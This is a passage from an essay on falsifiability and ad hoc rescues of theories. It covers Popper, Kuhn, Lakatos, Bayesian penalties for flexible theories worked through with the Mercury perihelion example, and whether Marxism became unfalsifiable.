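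Taken strictly, the rule does not fit even the case of Neptune. By Popper's first method of comparison, the repaired system is more falsifiable only if it keeps every potential falsifier of the old one. The actual path of Uranus contradicted Newton's laws combined with the assumption that there were seven planets, but it does not contradict them combined with the assumption that there are eight. The new system therefore lost a potential falsifier, as any successfully repaired system must. But it also gained new ones, such as a report of no planet near the predicted place. The rule works better as a requirement that a repair have testable consequences besides the result it was meant to explain.

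### A rescue that Popper misjudged

Popper's example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis came from nineteenth-century physics. Most physicists then thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium called the ether, and that the earth moved through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular arms of equal length, and reflected them back to the start.

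Suppose each arm has length *L*, light travels through the ether at speed *c*, and the earth moves through the ether at speed *v*. A round trip along the direction of the earth's motion should take (2*L*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²), and one at right angles to it should take slightly less, (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The interference pattern should therefore have shifted when Michelson and Morley turned the apparatus, but they found almost no shift.

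George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that objects shrink in the direction of their motion through the ether, by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This would make the two journey times equal, which would explain the result. At the earth's orbital speed, its diameter in the direction of motion would shrink by about six centimetres. A ruler could not detect this, because the ruler would shrink too.

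In 1934, Popper wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and served only to restore agreement with experiment. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that this was wrong. With the contraction, both journeys take (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which still depends on the earth's speed. If the arms have different lengths, *L*₁ and *L*₂, the two times differ by 2(*L*₁ − *L*₂) / (*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)). This difference should change during the year as the earth moves with or against the sun's own motion through the ether. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had run such an experiment in 1932 and had not found the change. The contraction hypothesis was therefore testable, and without further assumptions it failed the test.

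Popper accepted the correction in a note to *Falsifiability*. He added that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity, so it could illustrate that some hypotheses are more ad hoc than others. This is a sensible retreat, but the mistake reveals a practical problem with his rule, which is that people judging a new hypothesis may not yet know what follows from it or what experimenters will be able to measure. When Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay, he feared that nobody would ever detect it, but physicists did in 1956.

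### Kuhn on ordinary research

Popper's rules suggest that good scientists regularly put their basic theories at risk, but Kuhn thought they rarely do. He described most research as "normal science", in which scientists take a shared framework for granted and use it to solve puzzles. In the essay that opens Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he argued that scientists constantly test their guesses about how to solve a puzzle. If a guess fails, their colleagues blame them rather than the framework, just as people blame a chess player who cannot solve a chess problem rather than the rules of chess.

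One of Kuhn's examples was the moon's orbit. The point at which the moon comes closest to the earth moves slowly around the earth, and Newton's calculations gave only half the observed rate. Mathematicians failed to remove the discrepancy for about sixty years. Some proposed changing the law of gravity, but most did not take these proposals very seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that Newton's law gave the right answer and that the error was in the mathematics, not in the law or any auxiliary hypothesis. Anyone who had rejected the law because of the discrepancy would have been wrong.

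Kuhn thought that if scientists fail to solve important puzzles for long enough, they lose confidence in their framework and begin to consider alternatives, but they give it up only when they have another to replace it. The history of Mercury's orbit fits this description well.

Popper replied in the same volume that normal science exists but is a danger to science. He felt sorry for the normal scientist, who in his view had learned to apply a theory without learning to question it. Popper and Kuhn disagree partly about what scientists do and partly about what they ought to do. Clairaut's success supports Kuhn on the second point too, because Clairaut found the mistake only by continuing to work on a problem that seemed to count against Newton.

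### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who joined Popper's department in London in 1960, agreed with Kuhn that scientists are often right to keep a theory that has made false predictions. But he also wanted a standard for judging whether their reasons for keeping it are good.

Imre Lakatos illustrated the problem with an imaginary story about a physicist who lived before Einstein. The physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, and the planet strays from it. He suggests that it is being disturbed by an unknown planet too small for existing telescopes to detect. Astronomers spend three years building a larger telescope and find nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unknown planet, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud does not detect it. He suggests that a magnetic field disturbed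 the satellite's instruments, but another satellite finds no such field. Either someone thinks of another explanation or everyone forgets the matter, and nobody regards Newton's theory as refuted.

All the physicist's suggestions satisfy Popper's rule, because each can be tested, and each fails its test. The rule excludes untestable rescues but does not limit how many testable ones a defender may try. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, concluded that scientists always test a "maze of theories", and that an experiment can at most show an inconsistency somewhere in the maze.

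He proposed that we should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that the theories share a "hard core" of claims that the scientists have decided not to give up, such as Newton's four laws, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the number and masses of the planets. When a prediction fails, the scientists change the belt and keep the core. They also have a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton, for example, first worked out the orbit of a single planet around a fixed sun, then allowed the sun to move and added other planets. He knew that his first model was false, so he did not need an observation to know that he should change it.

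A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these are correct. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts others have discovered. The Neptune hypothesis was progressive because it led astronomers to an unknown planet. The rescues in Lakatos's story led to new predictions, but none came true, so they did not count as progress.

Lakatos could therefore explain why astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for more than fifty years after Le Verrier announced the problem with Mercury. The programme was succeeding elsewhere, and there was no better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer example. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected this shift until 1838. If astronomers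 had insisted on seeing the shift first, they would have rejected a correct theory for almost three centuries.

### When should scientists give up?

That example also raises a problem for Lakatos. If a theory can recover after such a long time, a degenerating programme may later become progressive, and Lakatos gave no date by which its supporters must abandon it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made this objection in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. He argued that if scientists may wait for a programme to recover, there is no reason they should not wait a little longer. Without a time limit, Lakatos's standard therefore never forbids anyone to continue, and any time limit would be arbitrary.

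Lakatos accepted that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it. Its supporters may gamble on a recovery, but they must be honest about the programme's record and admit that they are gambling. He also thought that editors could refuse to publish their papers and that funding bodies could refuse them money. He meant his theory to judge how programmes had performed so far, not to tell individual scientists what to work on next.

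Feyerabend thought this conceded his point. He was right that scientists cannot use Lakatos's theory to decide when to abandon a programme. But the theory is still useful, because people can compare the records of two programmes without knowing which will do better in future. A foundation with one grant to give has to make such a comparison, even though it may choose badly.

Duhem had faced the same problem sixty years earlier and answered that scientists must rely on "good sense". Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, kept adding assumptions to the particle theory of light to defend it against new experiments. He gave up after Foucault measured the speed of light in water. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought it would have been unreasonable to continue. The philosopher Milena Ivanova notes that Duhem did not think anyone could give a rule for choosing between a radical change and a cautious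 one.

Good sense is hard to recognise at the time, as Duhem's own career shows. Gillies points out that Duhem rejected atomism, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Einstein's theory of relativity, all of which later succeeded. Gillies suggests that Duhem may have realised how much a physicist needs good sense because he lacked it himself.

### Defences added to a doctrine and defences built into it

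In the examples so far, scientists changed something after a prediction failed. Boudry (2011) points out in *Here be Dragons*, drawing on work with Johan Braeckman, that some doctrines don't need such changes because they already contain a reply to any unwelcome evidence. He uses the term "epistemic defense mechanism" for a protective feature of the doctrine itself, and "immunizing strategy" for an argument that believers bring in from outside it.

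An astrologer uses an immunizing strategy if she makes a prediction from a client's date of birth and then, when the prediction fails, says that the position of the stars at conception also matters. Her original method did not mention conception, and hardly anyone knows exactly when they were conceived. Boudry also describes a religious movement, now known as Jehovah's Witnesses, that expected Christ to return in 1873–74. When nobody saw him, its members concluded that he had returned invisibly. In both cases, the earlier claim could have turned out wrong, and an observer can compare it with the later one.

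Conspiracy theories often have built-in defences. If a powerful group has hidden its actions, we should expect to find little evidence of them and some false evidence pointing elsewhere. A believer can therefore treat missing or contrary evidence as a sign of the conspirators' skill. Boudry's examples include the historian David Jacobs, who argued that aliens abduct people and attributed the weak evidence to the aliens' interference with witnesses' memories. *On Epistemic Black Holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2023) uses the term "epistemic black holes" for belief systems like this, which posit intelligent beings who deliberately evade detection.

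Popper's rule for auxiliary hypotheses does not help with these cases, since the believer has not added anything, so a critic has to ask what the doctrine ruled out in the first place. Real conspirators also hide evidence, and a claim about a conspiracy can still be falsifiable. An investigator who says that a particular official made a payment on a particular day can turn out to be wrong, for instance if bank records that the official could not have altered show no payment. The claim becomes untestable if she responds to every such record by enlarging the conspiracy to include whoever kept it.

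It can be hard to tell whether a defence is part of a doctrine or a later addition. Some parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers, say that these powers weaken when sceptics are present. This looks like an excuse for failed experiments, but the idea is much older than modern parapsychology. Followers of the eighteenth-century healer Franz Anton Mesmer advised one another not to perform in front of inquisitive people. John Beloff, a well-known psychical researcher, described psychic phenomena as "actively evasive", which makes elusiveness part of their supposed nature. Boudry observes that nobody has the authority to decide which of these statements are part of the theory and which are only claims made by its defenders.

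## Why is it a weakness to explain every outcome?

Popper thought that explaining everything was a weakness in a theory, but he didn't prove this in *Science*. The clearest argument for his view comes from probability theory. This is awkward for Popper, because he denied that scientists should judge theories by how probable they are.

### Sharing out probability

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed evidence, which is different from the probability that the hypothesis is true. If a coin is tossed once and lands heads, the hypothesis that it has two heads has a likelihood of 1, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. The hypothesis is still probably false, because very few coins have two heads.

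Bayes' rule, which comes from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two quantities. For two hypotheses *A* and *B* and some evidence *E*, it can take this form:

*P*(*A* | *E*) / *P*(*B* | *E*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] × [*P*(*E* | *A*) / *P*(*E* | *B*)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds of *A* against *B* after seeing the evidence. It equals the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

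In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) imagine a friend known for pranks who tosses a coin to decide who does a chore, and who wins if it lands heads. A two-headed coin gives heads a probability of 1 and a fair coin gives it ½, so each head doubles the odds that the friend is cheating, and five in a row multiply them by 32. A single tail would prove that the coin does not have two heads, but no sequence of tosses could strictly contradict the hypothesis that it is fair.

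Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A sharp theory assigns a probability of 0.9 to outcome 7 and about 0.011 to each of the other nine. A flexible theory assigns 0.1 to every outcome. An experimenter who considers the two theories equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1.

If outcome 7 occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the sharp theory. If any other outcome occurs, the ratio is 0.011 / 0.1, or one ninth, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the flexible theory.

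Outcome 7 does not contradict the flexible theory, and its supporters could say that they had allowed for it. But the outcome still favours the sharp theory, which gave it nine times the probability. The flexible theory could not have given outcome 7 a higher probability without giving some other outcome a lower one, because the probabilities of the ten outcomes must add up to 1. A theory therefore cannot make every outcome likely, however well it seems to explain each one afterwards.

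The effect can be very large. Publishers of mathematical tables used to protect their work from copying by rounding numbers that ended in 5 up or down at random. Jefferys and Berger consider a table of 1,000 sines, about 100 of which would end in 5. If a rival's table has the same pattern of rounding, the hypothesis that the rival copied it has a likelihood of 1, while the hypothesis that the rival calculated it independently has a likelihood of 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Independent calculation is compatible with any pattern, but that doesn't count in its favour, because its probability is spread over all the possible patterns.

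### Not every outcome can count in favour

Before the ten-outcome experiment, the experimenter should expect outcome 7 with a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. Her confidence in the sharp theory is therefore equally likely to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 or fall to 0.1. The average of these two values is 0.5, the same as her starting confidence.

The same holds for any hypothesis *H* and any observation *E*. Since *E* must either occur or not occur, the law of total probability gives:

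*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*) × *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*) × *P*(not *E*)

The present probability of *H* is an average of its probability if we see *E* and its probability if we don't, weighted by *P*(*E*) and *P*(not *E*), which add up to 1. An average cannot be smaller than both of the numbers being averaged. So if seeing *E* would raise the probability of *H*, failing to see *E* must lower it, as long as both are possible. With ten possible outcomes, *P*(*H*) is an average of ten numbers, and they cannot all be larger than *P*(*H*).

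Popper wrote that to admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler, it seemed that "whatever happened always confirmed" these thinkers' theories. But if confirming a theory means raising its probability, no theory can be confirmed by every possible outcome.

The rule also governs the size of the changes, as LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis has a 0.6 probability of being correct and a test has a 0.8 probability of coming back positive. If a positive result would raise the probability of the diagnosis to 0.7, a negative one must lower it to 0.2, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The test will probably make her slightly more confident, but there is a 0.2 probability that it will make her much less confident.

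*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the rule to witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described in 1631 how the accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one half of each argument, which might have sounded reasonable. Spee had heard many confessions and could see that every answer led to the same verdict. If a good life made it more likely that a woman was a witch, a bad life would have to make it less likely.

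Some philosophers use "confirm" in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on confirmation describes a view on which evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis is more likely true than false given the evidence. In this sense, every outcome can confirm a theory. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of Marxism may still be at least 95 per cent sure after reading the newspaper, whatever it reports. But her confidence comes from whatever convinced her beforehand, and she cannot cite each day's paper as a further reason.

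The rule allows a theory to gain from opposite events if some third event would count against it. This matters for Popper's example of the man who drowns a child and the man who rescues one. Suppose an Adlerian claimed that feelings of inferiority drive people to drastic acts of either kind, while a rival psychologist thought most people would simply shout for help. With invented numbers, their theories might compare like this:

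| What the man does | Adlerian theory | Rival theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowns the child | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Attempts a rescue | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Shouts for help | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The drowning and the rescue would each double the odds in favour of this Adlerian theory, and a man shouting for help would lower them. Popper complained that Adler's followers could explain the shouting too, perhaps as a fear of failure. If their theory gives each act exactly the same probability as the rival theory does, every ratio in the last column is 1. Adler's "thousandfold experience" would then be no evidence for his theory, because multiplying the odds by 1 a thousand times does not change them.

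### Three kinds of flexibility

Critics who say that a theory "explains everything" may have different faults in mind. One is that the theory spreads its probability over many outcomes, as the flexible theory does in the example with ten outcomes. Such a theory can still be easy to test with repeated observations. The hypothesis that a die is fair gives each face a probability of one sixth, so no single throw is surprising, but it also implies that about 10 of every 60 throws will be sixes. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the die is loaded so that a six comes up one time in three. Twenty sixes in 60 throws would favour the loaded die by about 139 to 1, and ten sixes would favour the fair die by about 68 to 1.

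A theory may instead assign no probabilities. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, fits every possible motion if a physicist may suppose whatever forces she likes. Nobody can calculate a likelihood for the second law alone, so an observed path neither supports it nor counts against it. Adding a law about the forces, as Newton did with his law of gravity, solves this problem.

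Popper called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. If an astrologer tells a client to expect a change in her circumstances, the prediction is almost certain to come true whether or not the stars have any influence, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Finally, a theory's defenders may choose their explanation after the event. Suppose a theory has ten versions, each of which gives a probability of 0.9 to a different one of ten outcomes and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. When outcome 7 occurs, a defender picks the version that favoured it and claims that the theory gave it a probability of 0.9. But he had no reason to prefer any version before the experiment, so the theory's probability for outcome 7 was the average over the ten versions, (0.9 + 9 × 0.011) / 10, or about 0.1. He has overstated the theory's likelihood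 by a factor of nine, and the theory predicted outcome 7 no better than one that gives all ten outcomes equal probability.

Explaining every outcome is a weakness even when each explanation is specific, as when an analyst chooses between repression and sublimation only after learning what a man did. To prevent this, Popper held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

A theory may also gain support from results that were already known when its author proposed it. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos and some of his collaborators held that old evidence counts as long as the theorist did not use it to build the theory. If he did, the theory was bound to agree with that evidence, so the evidence did not test it. One of the collaborators,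 Elie Zahar, argued that Einstein did not need the figures for Mercury to arrive at general relativity, so they could still support it. Other philosophers reject this rule, but the average over versions suggests why it is nearly right. Fitting a theory to a known result is a problem to the extent that the theorist could have fitted it to a different result just as easily.

### What an adjustable number costs

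In most sciences, the versions of a theory differ in the value of some number, such as the mass of an unseen planet. If the theory does not fix that number, scientists can set it to fit the data, and they call it a free parameter. Adding free parameters always lets a theory fit the data at least as well. Given seven measurements of a falling object, a student can find an equation with seven adjustable numbers whose curve passes exactly through every point. Galileo's law of falling bodies has three adjustable numbers and will usually miss most of the points slightly. Physicists still prefer Galileo's law, and the seven-number equation is likely to do much worse on the next measurement.

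Bayes' rule gives a reason for the preference. The marginal likelihood of a theory with a free parameter is its average likelihood over all the values the parameter might have had, with more weight given to those that seemed more plausible beforehand. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay writes it as the likelihood of the best-fitting version multiplied by an "Occam factor", named after Ockham's razor, the principle that explanations should be no more complicated than necessary. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* explains that this factor depends on how the parameter's possible range beforehand compares with the much smaller range that the data permit. If the parameter could have been anywhere from 0 to 100, and the data fix it with a standard error of 2, the factor is about one twentieth.

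Jefferys and Berger worked this out for Mercury, using the evidence available in the early 1920s. They took their measurement from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who rejected relativity. He put the unexplained movement of Mercury's perihelion at 41.6 arcseconds per century, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. General relativity predicted 42.9, and Einstein had no parameter he could adjust to change that prediction.

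The rival was Newton's theory with something adjustable added, such as a ring of dust around the sun or a small change to the law of gravity. Jefferys and Berger asked what someone who held this theory should have expected before seeing the measurement. Newton's theory had done so well that a small deviation from it was more likely than a large one, and the deviation could have been in either direction. Whatever caused a deviation of 100 arcseconds would also have affected Venus, the earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Jefferys and Berger therefore represented the rival's predictions by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds.

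Since a measurement can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, the comparison uses the heights of the two curves at 41.6. The height is 0.16 for general relativity and 0.0056 for the adjustable theory. The measurement therefore favours general relativity by 28.6 to 1, although Poor published the data in an argument against it.

With its parameter set to give exactly 41.6, the adjustable theory's curve would have had a height of 0.20, slightly better than Einstein's 0.16. It did worse overall because averaging over all the values the parameter might have had divides that height by about 35.

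The standard deviation of 50 was a rough estimate, so Jefferys and Berger tried others. With a bell curve of any width, the ratio in favour of Einstein never falls below 27.76. With any curve that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides, it is still at least 15 to 1. Someone who initially thought the adjustable Newtonian theory was a hundred times more likely than Einstein's would still prefer it after this one measurement, but only by about 3.5 to 1.

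The result depends on centring the curve on zero. If astronomers had measured the dust near the sun in some other way and calculated that it should move Mercury's perihelion by 42 arcseconds, Newtonian theory would also have made a sharp prediction and would not have been penalised. The calculation counts against the freedom to adjust the theory, and only indirectly against Newtonian theory itself.

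A free parameter can also be worth its cost. Costa, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, considers whether errors in the predicted path of Uranus justified adding an unknown planet to Newton's theory. The likelihood ratio in favour of the planet is:

*B* = exp(½*z*² × λ / (1 + λ)) / √(1 + λ)

Here λ is larger when the range of effects the planet might have had is wide compared with the errors of measurement, and *z* measures how closely the deviations of Uranus follow the pattern that such a planet would cause. Dividing by √(1 + λ) is the penalty for the extra parameter. Suppose λ is 99, which makes the penalty a factor of 10. The evidence is then about 6 to 1 against the planet if *z* is 1, and about 24,000 to 1 in its favour if *z* is 5. This makes the distinction between a reasonable auxiliary hypothesis and an ad hoc one more exact.

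### Popper's case against probability

Popper would not have welcomed this defence of his idea, because he held that scientists want theories with a great deal of content, and that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has more content than "it will rain on Friday", and it is less likely to be true because it can be wrong in more ways. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) described the logical probability of a statement as the complement of its falsifiability. A tautology has the highest possible probability and cannot be falsified, so aiming only for probability would favour statements with no content about the world. Popper therefore used "corroboration" for the standing a theory gains by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and he insisted that corroboration is not a probability.

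Bayesians, who use probabilities to represent degrees of belief, can accept that bold theories start with low probabilities. They reply that correct predictions can also raise the probabilities of these theories the most. If a hypothesis *H* implies an observation *E*, Bayes' rule reduces to *P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*). Suppose *H* starts with a probability of 0.001. Observing *E* raises this to only about 0.0011 if *E* had a probability of 0.9, but to 0.1 if *E* had a probability of 0.01. This is very close to Popper's requirement that confirmations count only if they come from "risky predictions", meaning predictions of events that we would not have expected without the theory.

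On the Bayesian account, irrelevant additions also count against a theory, even if they leave it as falsifiable as before, as when Newton's theory is combined with the claim that a ceremony forces the devil to appear. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, by the philosophers John Earman and Wesley Salmon, shows that the same evidence adds less to the probability of a hypothesis with irrelevant content than to that of the hypothesis alone. If an observation raises the probability of Newton's theory from 0.5 to 0.8, and the unrelated claim about the ceremony has a probability of 0.01, the probability of the combination rises only from 0.005 to 0.008.

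Popper had stronger arguments than the one about content, including that a universal law has a probability of zero because it covers infinitely many cases. If each swan has a 0.99 chance of being white, the chance that a thousand swans are all white is about 0.00004, and for an unlimited number of swans it is zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. But this calculation assumes that the colour of each swan is independent of the others, which rules out learning from experience, because seeing a thousand white swans would then give us no information about the next one. A Bayesian can reject that assumption and give the law a small probability above zero, though logic does not determine how small.

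The British scientist Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed in 1921 that simpler laws, meaning those with fewer adjustable parameters, should start with higher probabilities. But every circle is an ellipse, so "planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "planets move in ellipses". The proposal makes sense only if circles are compared with non-circular ellipses. Jeffreys doubted that anyone would ever state the rule precisely enough to give every law an exact probability. The penalty for free parameters in the Mercury calculation comes from the likelihoods, so it does not rely on this rule.

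In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller published an argument that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, they divided *H* into two claims, "*H* or *E*" and "*H* or not *E*", which together are equivalent to *H*. *E* implies the first claim. They took the second to be the part that goes beyond the evidence, and proved that *E* can never raise its probability.

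The proof is correct, but the second claim is a strange choice. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of rain on each of two days, and a 0.8 chance that Saturday's weather will be the same as Friday's. Let *H* be the claim that it rains on both days and *E* the claim that it rains on Friday. "*H* or not *E*" then means that if it rains on Friday, it also rains on Saturday. Rain on Friday lowers the probability of that claim from 0.9 to 0.8. But it raises the probability of rain on Saturday from 0.5 to 0.8, and rain on Saturday surely goes beyond rain on Friday.

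Popper was right that high probability cannot be the only aim of science, since scientists would then never propose anything bold. But they can still use probability to judge how well a bold theory has done.

### Falsification as elimination

In a 2025 article, Costa tries to reconcile the two sides by redefining falsification. On this account, evidence eliminates a theory when it makes the theory's probability negligible compared with a rival's. A strict contradiction is the extreme case, in which the evidence has zero probability under the theory. A test is severe if the probabilities of its possible results differ greatly from one rival theory to another.

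Costa illustrates this with Mercury, using a measurement of 43 arcseconds with a standard deviation of 0.5. At first, the evidence favours general relativity over Newton's theory with the supposed planet Vulcan by only about 400 to 1. Costa then adds the failed searches for Vulcan, and the ratio grows to about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The ratio should grow, since a planet that nobody can find is a poor explanation, but its size is unconvincing. Costa treats decades of unsuccessful searching as one measurement of Vulcan's effect, with a result of zero and a standard deviation of 5 arcseconds. Nobody made such a measurement, and a bell curve gives extremely small probabilities to values far from its centre. A curve that fell away more slowly would give a much smaller ratio.

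Costa also attributes to Popper the view that scientists can refute a theory only when they have a better one. But Popper does not require a rival theory before judging a theory falsified, as his example of the white ravens shows.

The difference between Bayes' rule and Popper's approach matters when every available theory is wrong. Bayes' rule can compare only the hypotheses that someone has listed. If there are two and both fit the evidence badly, the one that fits better may still end up with a probability close to 1. A statistician can add "neither of these" to the list, but she cannot easily say how probable the evidence would be if neither were true. Popper's approach allows scientists to conclude that both theories have failed.

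Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher, has developed Popper's idea of a severe test without assigning probabilities to theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks how often a test would produce such a favourable result if the hypothesis were false. This works well for a controlled drug trial, where researchers can calculate how often a useless drug would appear to help. It is harder to apply to general relativity, because the theory could be false in countless ways that lead to different predictions. Bayesians face much the same difficulty when they estimate how probable a result would be if neither of two rival theories were true.

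### Would a true theory not fit everything too?

A Marxist or a Freudian might object that a true theory would also agree with everything that happens. If so, it seems unfair to count such agreement as a weakness.

A theory that would fit any outcome gains little support from fitting the one that occurs. A correct tide table agrees with every high tide, but it would have been wrong if the sea had come in two hours later. The statement that the sea comes in from time to time agrees with the same tides and would also have agreed with the later ones. Both have a perfect record, but that record strongly supports only the tide table.

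In the example with ten outcomes, suppose the sharp theory is true. Over 100 repetitions, outcome 7 will occur about 90 times. Each of these results multiplies the odds in favour of the sharp theory by nine, and each of the other ten divides them by nine. The odds therefore end up at about 9<sup>80</sup> to 1, or roughly 10<sup>76</sup> to 1, against the flexible theory, even though it permitted all 100 results.

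A flexible theory can also be true. Most coins are fair, and if the ten outcomes are equally likely, the evidence will soon favour the flexible theory over the sharp one. Popper noticed that a theory gains little support from agreeing with events if it would have agreed equally well with other events, but this defect is no reason to think the theory false.

Popper's charge that Marxism can explain any outcome is harder to prove than he suggested. A Marxist who finds confirmation on every page of the newspaper has explained only things that happened, which a believer in a true theory could also do. A critic has to show that Marxists would have explained the opposite news just as easily. The best evidence would be the predictions Marxists made and what they said when those predictions failed.

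## Did Marxism become unfalsifiable?

Popper thought that Marx's theory was testable at first and later became unfalsifiable. In *Science*, he wrote that some of its earlier versions made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and that these proved false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which in Popper's view saved the theory but made it irrefutable. He thought psychoanalysis, by contrast, had never been testable.

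Popper's charge that Marxism became unfalsifiable concerns the doctrine Marxists later defended, since Marx's original predictions are as falsifiable now as when he made them. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, note that for Popper people could become pseudoscientists by clinging to a rejected scientific theory. To judge the charge, we need to know what Marx predicted, what happened, and what Marxists said before and after.

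### What Marx predicted

Marx summarised his theory of history in an 1859 preface. People produce what they need using "forces of production", such as tools and skills, and under "relations of production", which determine who controls the work and who receives the product. These relations at first help the forces develop but later hold them back, and then a period of revolution begins. Marx added that no form of society disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

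In a 1990 article translated into Portuguese as *Marxismo como Ciência* (2025), the sociologist Michael Burawoy explains how Marx applied this theory to capitalism. Competition forces capitalists to keep buying new machinery, which lowers the rate of profit. Factories also produce more than badly paid workers can afford to buy. In the resulting crises, large firms take over small ones and unemployment grows, until a few capitalists face a large, poor and increasingly organised working class.

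In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that even if workers became poorer, a socialist revolution need not follow. Misery might make them give up hope instead. If they revolted and won, they might divide once they no longer had a common enemy, and their leaders might become a new ruling class.

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, also argued that Marx attempted the wrong kind of prediction, a long-range historical forecast. Scientists usually predict what will happen under certain conditions. For example, an economist can predict that shortages and price controls will lead to a black market if nobody punishes the traders. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and modern society is neither. This is a reason to expect long-range historical forecasts to fail, but a forecast that can fail is still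 testable.

Popper blamed the loss of testability largely on dialectic. Marx took this idea, that things develop by producing their own opposites, from the philosopher Hegel. Marx wrote in *Capital* that the change from capitalism to socialism would be much less violent and difficult than the rise of capitalism had been. Popper thought that few Marxists would still call that prediction successful, but that dialectic was vague enough to explain whatever happened instead. He was right that dialectic alone predicts nothing, but Marx's claims about wages, classes and profits are more specific.

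### A revolution in the wrong country

Marxists generally expected the first socialist revolution to take place in an advanced industrial country, but it took place in Russia in 1917, when most Russians were peasants. Popper thought the order of events also contradicted Marx. In Marx's theory, economic change leads to political change, but in Russia the Communists took power first and then used it to industrialise the country.

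Marx had already qualified his view of Russia. In 1881 the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked him whether the country's village communes, in which peasants held land in common, were bound to disappear. He replied that his account of how peasants lose their land applied only to western Europe, and that the commune could be the starting point for a new society if people removed the pressures destroying it. The letter was not published until the 1920s, but in 1882 he and his collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote publicly that the communes could lead to communism if a Russian revolution set off workers' revolutions in the West and the two supported each other.

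Leon Trotsky went further in 1906, eleven years before the Communists took power. According to Burawoy, he argued that Russia's capitalists were too weak to overthrow the tsar because they depended on the state and on foreign investment. Russian workers had only recently left the land, and many worked together in huge modern factories. Trotsky expected these workers to lead the revolution against the tsar and then continue it to socialism. If workers in the West did not follow, he thought, the Russian Revolution would turn against itself.

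Trotsky misjudged the West, but his revision of Marxism made new predictions and several came true, so it was not an ad hoc rescue. The revision can also be tested elsewhere, because it implies that countries that industrialise late, with foreign capital and large factories, should have unusually militant workers. Burawoy mentions Brazil and South Africa as later examples.

The collapse of the Soviet Union is also less damaging to Marx than it may seem. Wright points out in *Class Analysis, History and Emancipation* that classical Marxism gives reason to expect socialist revolutions in poor countries to fail in their aims. Georgi Plekhanov, a leading Russian Marxist, argued before 1917 that Russia would have to go through capitalism before it could reach socialism.

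Marx's statement that a society must develop all the productive forces it has room for before it can be replaced is hard to test. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, used it to explain why there had been no revolution in Germany, arguing that capitalism still had room to grow and the workers were not ready. Burawoy criticises him for moving the revolution to an unspecified future. If a revolution fails, a Marxist can say that it came too early, and if none occurs, that capitalism isn't finished. Popper's charge is fair against Kautsky on this point. To make the claim testable, Marxists would have to say in advance how to tell when capitalism has run out of room.

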